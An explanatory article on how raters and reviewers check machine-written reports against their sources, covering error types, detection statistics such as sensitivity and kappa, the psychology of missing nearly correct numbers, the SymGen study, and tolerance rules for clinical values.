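# How people judge numbers and facts in machine-written reports

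## What raters and reviewers judge, and how their judgement is scored

Software now writes many routine reports that people used to write from records, such as match reports from game statistics, weather summaries from forecast data, discharge summaries from hospital charts and commentary from company accounts. Researchers call this task natural language generation, or data-to-text generation when the input is a table or other structured data. A report's source is the data, record, image or document it should describe. Fluent prose can disagree with its source in a single digit or a whole finding, so people compare the two. Raters judge a text to evaluate the system that wrote it, while reviewers check a draft before somebody uses or signs it.

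### Checking a passage against its source

Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, illustrate the comparison with a short basketball report. They assembled it from fragments of several systems' output and edited it by hand to keep it simple. The report covers the Memphis Grizzlies' win over the Phoenix Suns and contains twelve errors in five sentences.

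| In the passage | In the game records | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Grizzlies' record is 5–2 | 5–0 | Wrong number |
| Final score 102–91 | 102–91 | Correct |
| Game on Monday | Wednesday | Wrong name |
| Talking Stick Resort Arena | US Airways Center | Wrong name |
| Grizzlies "strong" in the first half, "out-scored" the Suns | Suns ahead at half-time | Two wrong words |
| First-half score 59–42 | 46–52 | Two wrong numbers |
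| Marc Gasol scored 18 points | 18 | Correct |
| Gasol led the Grizzlies | Mike Conley led with 24 | Wrong word |
| Isaiah Thomas "added" 15 points | 15 points, for the Suns | Misleading context |
| Thomas averages 19 points so far this season | No figure for that date | Uncheckable |
| Suns play next on the road | At home | Wrong word |
| Next opponent: Boston Celtics | Sacramento Kings | Wrong name |

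Anyone checking a report must first find each claim, then match it to the source. The opening sentence of the report contains ten claims: wins and losses for both teams, the winner, the day, two scores, the arena and the city. Three of them are wrong. The final score can be read directly from the source, but the input data that Thomson and Reiter describe had points by quarter and no half-time score, so checking the half-time score of 59–42 means adding two quarters for each team. Checking the next opponent requires a separate document, the schedule.

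People can quickly compare two values that look nothing alike. It is harder to spot a near-correct value, a wrong number close enough to the right one to look plausible, such as 38 for 37. They must then decide whether a difference counts as an error. For example, Thomson and Reiter count "strong" as an error when it describes the first half of a team that trailed by six points at half-time, though a lenient reader might accept the word. For numbers, this decision calls for a tolerance rule, which is a written rule for how far a stated number may differ from the source before it counts as an error. A person can miss an error at any step, by skipping the claim, looking in the wrong row, misreading a digit or excusing a difference they noticed.

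### Faithful and true

A statement is faithful if it agrees with the source and true if it agrees with the facts, and it can be one without the other. For example, if a nurse types a patient's weight as 82 kg when the scale showed 62 kg, a discharge summary that repeats the 82 kg is faithful to the nurse's record but gives the wrong weight.

Thomson and Reiter discuss the opposite case, in which a sentence is true but the input data does not support it. The system that wrote the sentence about the Suns' next game had no data on future games, so it made up the fixture. If the Suns had really been due to play in Boston, the sentence would have been true by luck. Raters would still mark it as an error if they checked it against the input, but not if they checked it against real-world facts. Thomson and Reiter prefer checking against real-world facts because they think it fits what users want.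 They also expect raters who know basketball to find it easier, since those raters can use familiar websites and tools. They acknowledge that other researchers disagree.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, apply the stricter standard, under which an output is unfaithful if any part of it lacks support in the input. In one of their examples, the input record gives a man's name (Frank Lino), his date and place of birth, and the caption "FBI surveillance photo". The generated sentence gives his birth details correctly but calls him a criminal defense attorney, which the record does not support. They distinguish statements that contradict the source from statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and note that many unsupported statements turn out to be true.

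Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the difference into symbols, for the case of answers that a judge compares with a reference answer. Write $R$ for the reference and $c$ for a claim in the text. $R \models c$ means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, and $R \models \neg c$ that it contradicts the claim. A test of faithfulness finds an error if

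$$\exists c:\; R \not\models c$$

whereas a test of factual correctness finds one only if

$$\exists c:\; R \models \neg c \;\lor\; (\text{verifiable}(c) \land \neg\,\text{true}(c))$$

where a verifiable claim is a specific one, such as a date, a name or a number. Both tests pass a correct answer with nothing added. Both fail a wrong answer, or a correct one with a false detail attached. They part over a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks: unfaithful, but not incorrect. (Even the test of factual correctness trusts the reference, since any contradiction counts as an error. If the reference is wrong, a true statement fails.)

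*HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for unsupported output from language models, bases the distinction entirely on which reference the judge consults. Two careful people can disagree about the same sentence because one checks it against the chart and the other uses a search engine, so the instructions need to name the source before anyone starts. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries and other texts that rely on supplied evidence.

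### Rating a system and approving a draft

Raters' work produces a figure about a system, such as errors per report, and the text they rate might not be passed on to anyone else. If raters catch 60% of the errors in the output of each of two systems, both error counts will be too low, but the better system will probably still look better, and anyone who knows the 60% rate can scale the counts back up. If the raters catch 80% of one system's errors and 40% of the other's, the ranking may be wrong.

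None of this arithmetic helps a reviewer, who has one draft to check. Any error they miss goes into the patient's file or the published accounts. But a reviewer, unlike most raters, can correct the text, ask a colleague, or recognise an error in the source from having examined the patient that morning. A reviewer may also let a harmless slip stand, while a rater has to count it because the same rule must apply to every text.

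### Kinds of error

The basketball table already shows most of the kinds of error that matter. A wrong number is 59 written for 46. Thomson and Reiter's wrong names cover people, places, organisations and days of the week, so Monday written for Wednesday counts as a wrong name. A wrong word can do more damage than a wrong digit. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a reviewer's comment describes a summary that reported a HINTS exam, a bedside test of eye movements for patients with dizziness, as positive when the original note had it as negative.

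Misleading context is harder to identify because every word may be right. Isaiah Thomas did score 15 points, but the sentence follows one about the Grizzlies' scoring, so "added" makes the reader put him on the wrong team. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) use a related category for facts that are technically true but leave out something important or distort the context. In their example, a description lists all four of a device's sensors as if they were a selection from many.

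Thomson and Reiter count a claim as uncheckable if a rater cannot check it against the available material, or could do so only with an unreasonable amount of work. For example, checking Thomas's scoring average at that point in the season would take a long search through earlier games, and no search could establish what the players were worried about.

An omission is the absence of something important that the source contains. The definition needs the word "important" because every summary leaves out most of its source, and *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* accordingly limits the term to information that safe and effective care requires. An omission can differ little from a false statement. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, one error turned a patient's allergy to prawns into "nil known", which is a false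 statement. A blank allergy line would have been an omission, and the next prescriber might have been no better off. *Large language models in healthcare* similarly notes that a missing contraindication (a reason not to give a treatment) may do as much harm as an invented fact. To find omissions, a checker has to start from the source and look for each item in the text, rather than the other way round. Thomson and Reiter's raters record errors by highlighting them in the text, but this suits omissions poorly, as Kasner and colleagues acknowledge, because there are no words to highlight.

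Researchers categorise errors differently. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) groups incorrect numbers, names and words into a single category of incorrect facts, and has separate categories for uncheckable claims, misleading claims and other errors. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* sorts errors into contradictions of the chart, unsupported assertions and omissions. An error count under one scheme may therefore include things that another scheme ignores.

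### Scoring the person who checks

Scoring a rater or reviewer requires an answer key that shows which statements are wrong. The key can come from a panel of careful raters or from seeded errors, which an evaluator plants on purpose. The scores are then calculated in the same way as for a medical test. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) explains this calculation with a two-by-two table. Here, a wrong statement corresponds to a diseased patient, and a flagged statement corresponds to a positive test.

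Take a report with 200 values, 10 of them wrong. A rater flags 7 values, of which 6 are truly wrong.

| | Value is wrong | Value is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 189 | 193 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Prevalence is the share of checked statements that are wrong. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the person flags, and the miss rate is one minus sensitivity. Specificity is the share of correct statements that the person leaves alone.

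$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{\text{wrong values}}{\text{all values}} = \frac{10}{200} = 0.05$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{wrong values flagged}}{\text{all wrong values}} = \frac{6}{10} = 0.60$$

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{correct values not flagged}}{\text{all correct values}} = \frac{189}{190} \approx 0.995$$

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is $(6 + 189)/200$, or 97.5%, even though the rater missed four of the ten errors. The score is high because the 189 easy verdicts on correct values far outnumber the ten verdicts on errors. A rater who flagged nothing would score 95%.

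There is a trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. Monaghan and colleagues show this by moving the cut-off of a blood test. People also have a cut-off, which is how sure they must be before they report an error. In their guidelines, Kasner and colleagues tell raters to mark only what they are sure about, which should reduce false alarms but lead to some misses. For a reviewer, it is often better to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer errors, since a false alarm takes only one more look at the source.

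How far to trust a flag also depends on prevalence, the share of values that are wrong. In the example, 6 of 7 flags are right. If only one value in 200 were wrong, with the same sensitivity and specificity, roughly 36% of flags would be right. Monaghan and colleagues treat sensitivity and specificity as essentially stable when prevalence changes. That is a fair approximation for a blood test but an assumption for a person, because someone who has found nothing wrong for an hour may not be searching as they did at the start.

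An evaluator who knows both rates can work back from the share of values flagged to the share that are really wrong:

$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{\text{share flagged} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

With 7 flags in 200 values, this correction recovers the true error rate of 5%. It doesn't identify the four errors the rater missed, so it can correct the result of an evaluation but can't help an editor fix those errors in a draft.

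### Agreement between raters

Often there is no answer key, so evaluators report how much two raters agree. Percentage agreement, $p_o$, is the share of items on which both give the same verdict. It has the same weakness as accuracy. Suppose two raters each flag 7 of the 200 values and have only 3 flags in common. They agree on those 3 and on the 189 values that neither flagged, so $p_o$ is 96%.

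Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each rater flagged values at random, at their own usual rate. If the raters flag shares $a$ and $b$ of the items, then $p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. For the two raters above, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.035, $p_e$ is about 0.932, and kappa is 0.41.

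Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart-rate traces as normal or abnormal. They agree on 85% of the traces, with a kappa of 0.69. In the 200-value example, kappa between the rater and the answer key is also 0.69, although they agree on 97.5% of the values. When errors are rare, agreement by chance is so high that a high percentage may mean very little. Vanbelle and colleagues also give the proportion of positive agreement, which ignores cases that neither rater flagged. It is the number of shared flags divided by the average number of flags per rater. For the two raters with 3 flags in common, it is 3/7, or 43%.

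Kappa requires a fixed list of items, as Kasner and colleagues point out, so it does not apply directly when raters can highlight any stretch of text. It also does not show the direction of error, so Valjakka and colleagues report the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) and the false-negative rate (the miss rate) beside it. A high kappa also does not mean that the raters are correct. If two raters miss the same four of ten errors and all their flags match, their kappa is 1, but each has a sensitivity of only 60%.

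### Automation bias and rater calibration

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking it needs. In the two-by-two table, it appears as wrong values that nobody flagged. Haste and tiredness can produce the same result, so low sensitivity alone does not show automation bias. To isolate the bias, a researcher has to compare how often people catch the problem with and without the machine's output.

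Rater calibration means training and testing raters so that they apply one standard and their confidence matches their accuracy. Raters without one standard can disagree about whether a sentence is wrong, as they did in Thomson and Reiter's pilot work when some took a basketball team's "frontcourt" to be three players and others two. Raters whose confidence matches their accuracy can still miss errors. Of the 193 values that the rater in the example left unflagged, 189 are correct. A rater who felt 98% sure of each of them would be very well calibrated but would still have missed four of the ten errors.

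## Why a nearly correct wrong number is accepted

*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants were given a practice example, a basketball report that listed Stephen Curry's total as 38 points instead of 37. A reader can miss this error in two ways. They may never look up Curry's total, because 38 points is believable for a star player, or they may look it up and not notice the difference. These failures have different causes, and psychologists studied both long before language models wrote reports.

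A formula helps to keep them apart. Let $\ell$ be the chance that a reader looks a value up, $a$ the chance that they accept a wrong value they have not looked up, and $m$ the chance that they miss the difference after looking. Then

$$\text{miss rate} = (1-\ell)\,a + \ell\,m$$

Suppose a reader looks up 70% of the values in a report (all figures here are invented). Of the wrong values they don't look up, they accept 95% of those that are nearly correct (38 for 37) and 30% of those that are far off (380 for 37). Of the wrong values they do look up, they still accept 2% of the nearly correct ones and 0.5% of the far-off ones. Overall, they accept about 30% of the nearly correct values and 9% of the far-off ones, and they never looked up nearly all of the nearly correct values they accepted. If they looked up everything, these rates would fall to 2% and 0.5%. The real figures could be quite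 different, but it matters a great deal whether readers accept a wrong value because they didn't look it up or because they looked it up and missed the difference.

### Accepting a value without looking it up

The simplest explanation is that people judge whether a statement is plausible instead of checking it. In *Plausibility Judgments Versus Fact Retrieval*, Lynne Reder (1982) had people read short stories and then judge sentences about them. Some had to decide whether they had read a sentence, others whether it was plausible given the story. Reder found that people often relied on plausibility even when the task was to remember, and did so more as time passed after reading. Her participants had no document to consult, and the sentences were about events in a story. A reviewer can consult the source, but judging plausibility takes much less effort than opening it.

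Judging a number by its plausibility also usually gives the right answer, because most values in a report are correct. Readers have no reason to change this habit unless someone else finds the errors they miss.

People can also miss an error that contradicts something they know. Erickson and Mattson (1981), in *From Words to Meaning*, asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Participants read the question aloud, so they had not skipped the name. The wrong name has to be related to the right one, and people notice the error if the question is about Nixon's ark. Reder and Kusbit (1991), in *Locus of the Moses Illusion*, explained the illusion as partial matching, in which people stop comparing a question with what they remember once the fit is good enough.

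A number close to the right one might be accepted in the same way. If someone watched the game and remembers that Curry scored in the high thirties, 38 fits that memory well enough. This is an analogy, since the wrong words in the original experiment were names. It applies best to a reviewer who already knows the facts, such as a doctor reading a summary about their own patient, because a rater who has never heard of the patient has no memory to compare the number with.

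Readers can also take an exact figure as a sign that the writer knew it. *Show Me the Numbers* (Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, 2014) found that people took precise estimates as a sign of confidence and preferred advice from those who gave them. This inference is reasonable for human advisers, who tend to say "about forty" when they are unsure, but poor for a language model, which can write "38" as easily as "about forty" whether or not the data contains the figure. Participants in these experiments were judging a person's confidence and were not asked to check a figure against a record.

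### Looking it up and still missing it

*Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality* (Moyer and Landauer, 1967) reports the best-known experiment on telling close numbers apart. People saw two digits side by side and said which was larger. They took longer when the digits were closer in value, such as 1 and 2 rather than 1 and 9. Psychologists call this the numerical distance effect and have reproduced it many times, including with two-digit numbers. A common explanation is that people turn each digit into a rough position on a mental number line, where neighbouring numbers overlap.

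The distance effect does not show that people checking a report will confuse 38 with 37. Most research on the effect has concentrated on reaction time, as Hepdarcan, Bulut and colleagues (2021) note in *The distance effect on discrimination ability and response bias during magnitude comparison*. Taking a fraction of a second longer to compare close numbers makes no difference to a reviewer who spends two minutes on a page. People also make more mistakes with close pairs, but typically in experiments that tell them to answer as fast as they can.

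The other problem is that reviewers judge whether two numbers are the same, not which is larger. The evidence for a distance effect in same-or-different tasks is mixed. Some researchers found slower answers for close digits, but they analysed only some of the digit pairs or grouped several distances together. When students did both tasks with the same pairs, the effect appeared when they chose the larger digit but not when they judged whether the digits matched. In the matching task, average response times for digits one, two and five apart differed by no more than about 5 milliseconds.

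Some of the difficulty of telling close numbers apart may come from the shapes of the digits, since digits like 8 and 9 both have a loop at the top. If shape matters most, 87 written for 37 might be easier to miss than the difference of 50 would suggest. This possibility weakens the distance effect as evidence that people accept wrong numbers because they are nearly correct, even though it is the only one of these classic findings directly about how close two numbers are.

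Those students saw both digits on one screen, but a reviewer usually has to remember a number from the text while scrolling through a chart or table to find the matching entry. Jacqueline Sachs (1967), in *Recognition Memory for Syntactic and Semantic Aspects of Connected Discourse*, showed how quickly people forget exact wording. Her participants listened to passages and then had to say whether a test sentence was identical to one they had heard. After less than half a minute of further speech, they still noticed most changes of meaning but were poor at noticing changes of wording.

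Brainerd and Gordon (1994), in *Development of Verbatim and Gist Memory for Numbers*, tested children's memory for numbers. They told the children how many of various things there were, then asked for exact numbers and for relations, such as which there were most of. They treated memory for the exact value and memory for the gist as separate. If adults checking reports also keep the gist longer, a reviewer might reach the right row remembering only "high thirties" and accept 37. Near-correct values would then be harder to catch the further the reader has to scroll or the more they read in between. One remedy is to show the reported number next to the source number.

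A reader can also find the wrong number elsewhere in the source and take it as confirmation. The basketball data that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used averages 644 fields per game, many of them small whole numbers, so the same value often appears in several places. The researchers tried a simple program that linked text to data by looking for identical values. It chose the right field only 35% of the time for text by GPT-3.5 and 46% for text by GPT-4. A person who searches a table for "38" is using the same method. In the practice example, the table did contain a 38, but it was the team's three-point shooting percentage.

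### The SymGen experiment

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested a tool called SymGen, short for symbolically grounded generation. Wherever a value should appear, the language model writes the name of a data field, such as the visiting team's city, and a program fills in the value. The program keeps track of where each value came from, so when the reader points at a number, the tool shows the name of its field and highlights the matching cell in the table.

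To test whether these links help people check a text, the researchers took summaries of five basketball games and made three incorrect variants of each, replacing one value per variant with another no more than two units away. Sixty participants each judged four summaries of different games beside the statistics, two with the links shown and two with them hidden. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing an error.

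Participants first did three practice rounds with the answers supplied. One summary was correct, one gave Andrew Bogut 7 rebounds where the table had 6, and one contained Curry's 38 points. The researchers discarded the results of anyone who got a practice round wrong. In the main task, participants decided whether the summary was consistent with the data. A timer stopped when they answered, and they then rated their confidence and the ease of the task from 1 to 5.

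Participants detected errors equally well with and without the links. The other measures did differ:

| | Links hidden | Links shown |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per summary | 2.50 minutes | 1.98 minutes |
| Confidence (5 = certain) | 4.44 | 4.63 |
| Ease (5 = easiest) | 3.63 | 4.14 |

The links saved about half a minute per summary, or roughly 20%. People also found the task easier and felt slightly more confident, but they were no more accurate. The extra confidence is unhelpful because it makes reviewers less likely to check again.

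The result is a little surprising, since the links should make this kind of error easy to spot. A reader who points at Curry's 38 points sees a label for the team's shooting percentage, and that mismatch is much easier to notice than the difference between 38 and 37. Perhaps participants didn't point at every number, or most of those who would catch the error with a link also caught it without one. MIT News' *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* (2024) acknowledges that the model may cite the wrong variable and the person checking may not notice.

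The "equally well" result is also imprecise. Sixty people judged two summaries in each condition, which gives 120 judgements per condition, about 60 of them on summaries with an error. With so few judgements, the uncertainty in the difference between the two detection rates could be as large as 18 percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed a ten-point improvement from links. Participants also gave one verdict on each whole summary, so someone who wrongly suspected a correct number in a summary with an error elsewhere would still have given the right answer.

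Every seeded error was small, which is the more important limit for the near-correct value problem. Without larger errors for comparison, the experiment cannot show that people miss small ones more often. The experiment also discouraged people from relying on plausibility. Practice rounds had shown them that a difference of one counts as an error, the instructions told them to compare the text with the table, and half the summaries contained a mistake. So $\ell$ in the formula was probably close to 1, and the experiment mostly measured $m$, how often people miss a difference they are looking for. A reviewer who has forty reports to sign and expects few errors may behave quite differently.

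### What makes a generated number look right

Nearly correct values can cause trouble only if systems produce them. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show one example in which a model added one to values it should have copied. Plausibility involves more than closeness to the correct value, though, and machines seem to make different errors from people.

*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) classifies the errors in 234 published corrections from the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei*. Of these errors, 79 were in numbers. In 29 of the 79, the wrong number had as many digits as the right one, such as capital of 30 million yen instead of 35 million, and another 24 were wrong dates. But 15 had the wrong number of digits, such as 2 tons instead of 20,000, and 11 had the wrong unit or period, such as a price per barrel that should have been per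 gallon. So about a third of the number errors were in scale or unit, which can make a figure wrong by a factor of ten or more.

The researchers then looked for the same kinds of error in two collections of false answers by language models. One had 245 answers with naturally occurring errors. The other had 375 answers to questions about numbers, and its makers had induced the errors. Across both collections, only one case was an error of digit count or unit, or a confusion of Japanese characters that sound alike. Most of the wrong numbers in the second collection had the same number of digits as the right answer.

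This suggests that a reader loses one of the easiest clues to an error when a machine writes the text, because its wrong numbers usually have the right number of digits. Such numbers can still be far off. If the correct number is 37, only four of the 89 other two-digit numbers are within two units of it. The comparison also involves answers to general questions, and a model that writes a report from a table may make other kinds of errors. For example, it may copy a patient's sodium level from the next row, and the result would look normal but could be any distance from the right value.

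The newspaper corrections also show that large errors can survive checking, which counts against a strong version of the claim about near-correct values. Writers and editors at a professional newspaper let through "2 tons" instead of "20,000 tons." The corrections can't show how often this happens, because they only include errors that somebody eventually noticed. Small errors may be missing from the list because nobody noticed them.

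Readers tend to look again at a misspelled or garbled sentence, but modern systems rarely write one, so readers lose another clue that something may be wrong. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, studied which errors ordinary readers could still find in fluent text. They trained crowd workers to use Scarecrow, a scheme with ten types of problem, and accepted only those who scored at least 90 out of 100 on a test. The workers then highlighted more than 41,000 passages with problems in 1,300 paragraphs of news text, some written by people and some by language models, and explained each problem.

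The workers had no source to check against. They could mark a number as "Bad Math" if it contradicted another number in the text or a known conversion, as in "over £1,000 ($18,868)". They could also mark a claim they knew was wrong. If a claim was specific and believable, they could only mark it "Needs Google", which Dou and colleagues did not count as an error. A nearly correct number would almost always be marked "Needs Google" or not marked at all.

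In general, larger models made fewer errors of common sense and general knowledge, but arithmetic errors did not fall with GPT-3, the largest. Those models are long out of date, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest. A more durable finding is that, with the best settings, GPT-3's paragraphs had as few marked errors as paragraphs by journalists. GPT-3 was given only an opening sentence and no data on the events, so it had no source for any new name or figure it added. Readers could mark only the errors they could see, and invented details may not look wrong.

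Tone also affects checking. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer either assertively, as if they knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if they did not, then asked crowd workers to mark several kinds of error in the answers. The workers trusted assertive answers more and were less likely to identify the factual errors in them. The researchers did not study numbers in particular or vary how wrong a statement was. Still, routine reports are nearly always assertive, so a wrong figure, as in "Curry scored 38 points", is stated as confidently as the right one would be.

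### How much rests on inference

There is decent evidence that people often rely on plausibility, remember gist longer than detail and trust a confident tone. There is less direct evidence that they miss near-correct values in reports more often than large errors. The classic experiments did not involve comparing a written report with its source, and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues planted only small errors, so their study could not compare the two. The evidence is even less direct for clinical reports, because the studies used digits on a screen and basketball scores rather than patients' charts. MIT News reported in 2024 that the SymGen researchers planned to study with physicians how the tool could identify errors in clinical summaries. That study could help test the claim if it included errors of several sizes.

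A direct test would plant errors of different sizes in the same place in a report and count how many people catch each one. The sizes need some thought, because a number can be close, believable and similar in meaning, and these don't always go together. Suppose a patient's blood sodium is 137 mmol/L, where the normal range is roughly 135 to 145:

| Written instead of 137 | Difference | Believable by itself? | Same gist? |
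|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 3 | Yes | Yes, normal |
| 134 | 3 | Yes | No, slightly low |
| 127 | 10 | Yes | No, clearly low |
| 173 | 36 | Barely | No, dangerously high |
| 1,370 | 1,233 | No | No, impossible |

If people only ask whether a value is believable, they should accept 140, 134 and 127 about equally often. If they remember the gist of the source, they should accept 140 and catch the rest. If they judge by numerical distance, 140 and 134 should be equally hard to catch and 127 easier. 173 has the right digits in the wrong order, so if people miss it surprisingly often, that would suggest they are misreading digits.

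Such an experiment would have to be larger than the SymGen one. Distinguishing a 60% detection rate from a 75% one fairly reliably takes about 150 judgements of each kind of error, or around 750 for the five rows. Participants should also write down the value they found in the source. Somebody who writes 137 and still approves 140 has seen the difference and decided it doesn't matter, while somebody who writes 140 has misread the chart or found the wrong entry. A blank suggests that they never looked. A simple count of misses wouldn't separate these cases, which need different remedies.

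Until somebody runs a test like this, it is reasonable to expect nearly correct values to be among the easier errors to miss, mainly because they look plausible. There is much less reason to expect this when people look up every value and see the two numbers side by side. It would be wrong to put a percentage on either case, or to assume that readers will catch large errors.

### When accepting the difference is reasonable

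Not every accepted difference is a mistake. People round numbers constantly, and a reader who objected to "about 40 points" for 37 would be a nuisance. If a writer rounds to the nearest unit $u$, the written number $r$ should be within half a unit of the true value $x$:

$$|x - r| \le \frac{u}{2}$$

A count of 37 can fairly be reported as 40, because rounding to the nearest ten allows a difference of up to 5. Reporting it as 38 is wrong, even though 38 is closer, because a number given to the nearest 1 can be off by only 0.5. Readers expect a round number to be approximate, but 38 looks like an exact count.

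The seeded errors in the SymGen experiment therefore can't be explained as rounding. Participants compared whole numbers with whole numbers, and they had been told in the practice rounds that reporting 7 rebounds instead of 6 was inconsistent. Outside an experiment, a fan reading about last night's game may well notice a difference of one and sensibly ignore it, because nothing depends on it.

A correctly rounded number can still differ from the source in a way that matters. A temperature of 37.6 °C rounds to 38, which many clinicians treat as the start of a fever, so a reviewer would be right to change it back. A good tolerance rule has to consider what readers will do with the number as well as how far it is from the source.

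## Deciding how wrong a number must be to count as an error

Suppose a hospital record gives a patient's ejection fraction as 40.6%, and a machine-written summary gives it as 41%. Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out per beat. One rater accepts 41% because it is 40.6% rounded to a whole number. Another marks an error because the two figures differ. Both raters read the numbers correctly, but they apply different rules because nobody has told them whether rounding counts as an error.

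Disagreement between raters about whether rounding is an error can badly distort an evaluation. If a summary has 20 correctly rounded values and one wrong value, a lenient rater counts one error and a strict rater counts 21. If the strict rater marks one system's output and the lenient rater marks another's, two equally good systems will look very different. Asking raters to be more careful won't help, because a careful strict rater will find more rounded values to count as errors.

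Specialists also disagree about what to count. In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at a dataset in which six radiologists compared chest X-ray reports with reference reports and counted the errors in six categories. On a scale where 1 is perfect correlation and 0 is none, the average correlation between two radiologists' counts ranged from 0.12 to 0.55 for errors they considered clinically significant and from −0.06 to 0.32 for insignificant ones, depending on the category and the set of reports. Some of these figures may be low because certain errors were rare. The radiologists gave no reasons, so we can't tell whether those who didn't count an error missed it or saw it and didn't think it counted.

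### What a tolerance rule can allow

Write $x$ for the value in the source and $r$ for the value in the report. The strictest rule is an exact match, $r = x$. A rounding rule accepts $r$ if it is $x$ correctly rounded to the digits the report gives. An absolute margin accepts any difference up to a fixed amount $d$, and a relative margin accepts any difference up to a fixed share $p$ of the source value:

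$$|x - r| \le d \qquad\text{or}\qquad |x - r| \le p\,|x|$$

A team can combine any of these rules with a requirement that units and dates always match. The table shows each rule applied to the same five invented values. The first four rules apply only to the digits.

| Record → report | Exact match | Rounding | Within 2 | Within 5% | Rounding, with unit and date exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ejection fraction 40.6% → 41% | Error | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
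| Ejection fraction 39% → 41% | Error | Error | Accept | Error | Error |
| Platelet count 248 → 251 | Error | Error | Error | Accept | Error |
| Thyroid drug 50 micrograms → 50 mg | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Error |
| Scan on 12 March → 13 March | Error | Error | Accept | Error | Error |

The drug dose is the most dangerous error in the table, a thousandfold overdose that passes all four digit-only rules. Even an exact match is not strict enough if raters compare only the digits. But a rater shouldn't object to 0.05 mg in place of 50 micrograms, because the quantity is the same. The rule should require the same quantity and allow correct conversions.

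Dates also need their own rule. A 5% margin applied to the day of the month rejects 13 March when the correct date is 12 March, because 1 is about 8% of 12, but accepts 30 March when the correct date is 29 March. A team could accidentally create this rule by applying one margin to every number in a report.

Rounding seems the most natural rule for copied values, but it needs two limits. The rule should state the fewest digits allowed for each quantity, because otherwise "40%" would be an acceptable version of 36%. The report also shouldn't add digits that the source doesn't have. If the source gives 41%, then 41.3% is an error, even though it rounds to 41%.

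The right absolute margin depends on the quantity. A difference of 2 is small for a platelet count of 248 but could be life-threatening for a potassium level of 3.5 mmol/L. A relative margin adjusts for size, which helps with large counts and sums of money, although 1% of $2 billion in revenue is still $20 million. Relative margins are confusing for values that are already percentages. "Within 5%" of an ejection fraction of 39% could mean within 5 percentage points or within 5% of 39, which is just under 2 points. The 41% in the table fails on the second reading but would pass on the first.

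### Copying a value and measuring it

Doctors usually measure ejection fraction from an ultrasound scan of the heart. They trace the outline of the chamber when it is fullest and when it is emptiest, and software estimates the two volumes:

$$\text{ejection fraction} = \frac{V_{\text{full}} - V_{\text{empty}}}{V_{\text{full}}}$$

If a heart chamber measures 120 ml when full and 73 ml when emptied, the ejection fraction is 39.2%. If a second doctor traces the emptied chamber slightly smaller, at 71 ml, it is 40.8%. Such differences are normal. In *A graphical analysis of aspects contributing to the spreading of measurements*, 42 cardiologists traced the same 15 scans at the same moments of the heartbeat. Their outlines still varied considerably, and experience made no difference to their ejection fractions.

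Reyes-Toledo, David-Pardo and colleagues (2026), in *Routine echocardiographic measurements in clinical practice*, compared two cardiologists who independently measured scans from a group of 63 people. One cardiologist's readings were only 1.13 percentage points higher on average, but individual readings differed by more. The standard error of measurement, which estimates the random error in a single reading, was 2.31 points. From this the researchers calculated the smallest difference between two readings that is unlikely to be measurement error alone:

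$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 2.31 \approx 6.4 \text{ points}$$

The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, and the $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both readings contain error. So if one scan gives 39% and the next 44%, the heart may not have changed.

If a report gives 41% where the record has 39%, that counts as an error, even though another cardiologist might well have measured 41%. The rater is checking whether the report is faithful to the record, and the figure in the record is not uncertain. A 6-point margin for copying would accept anything from 33% to 45%.

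A copying error also adds to any existing measurement error. If the true value is 36% and the cardiologist measured 39%, a report of 41% is 5 points off instead of 3. If the next scan gives 39% again, a doctor comparing it with the report will see a decline that never happened. And the wrong number may have come from an older scan or a different patient, which matters however small the difference is.

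A margin makes more sense when software measures the value itself, because there is no recorded number to copy. In *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement*, Qin, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested software that outlines organs on ultrasound images after a user marks the target. When the user marked it with a box, 96.0% of the software's measurements of fetal head circumference were within 5 mm of the expert value, but only 80.6% were within 3 mm. The researchers put the usual variation between human observers at 3–5 mm, so either margin is defensible. A team should choose the margin before it sees the results, because tightening it from 5 mm to 3 mm raises the failure rate from 4% to 19%.

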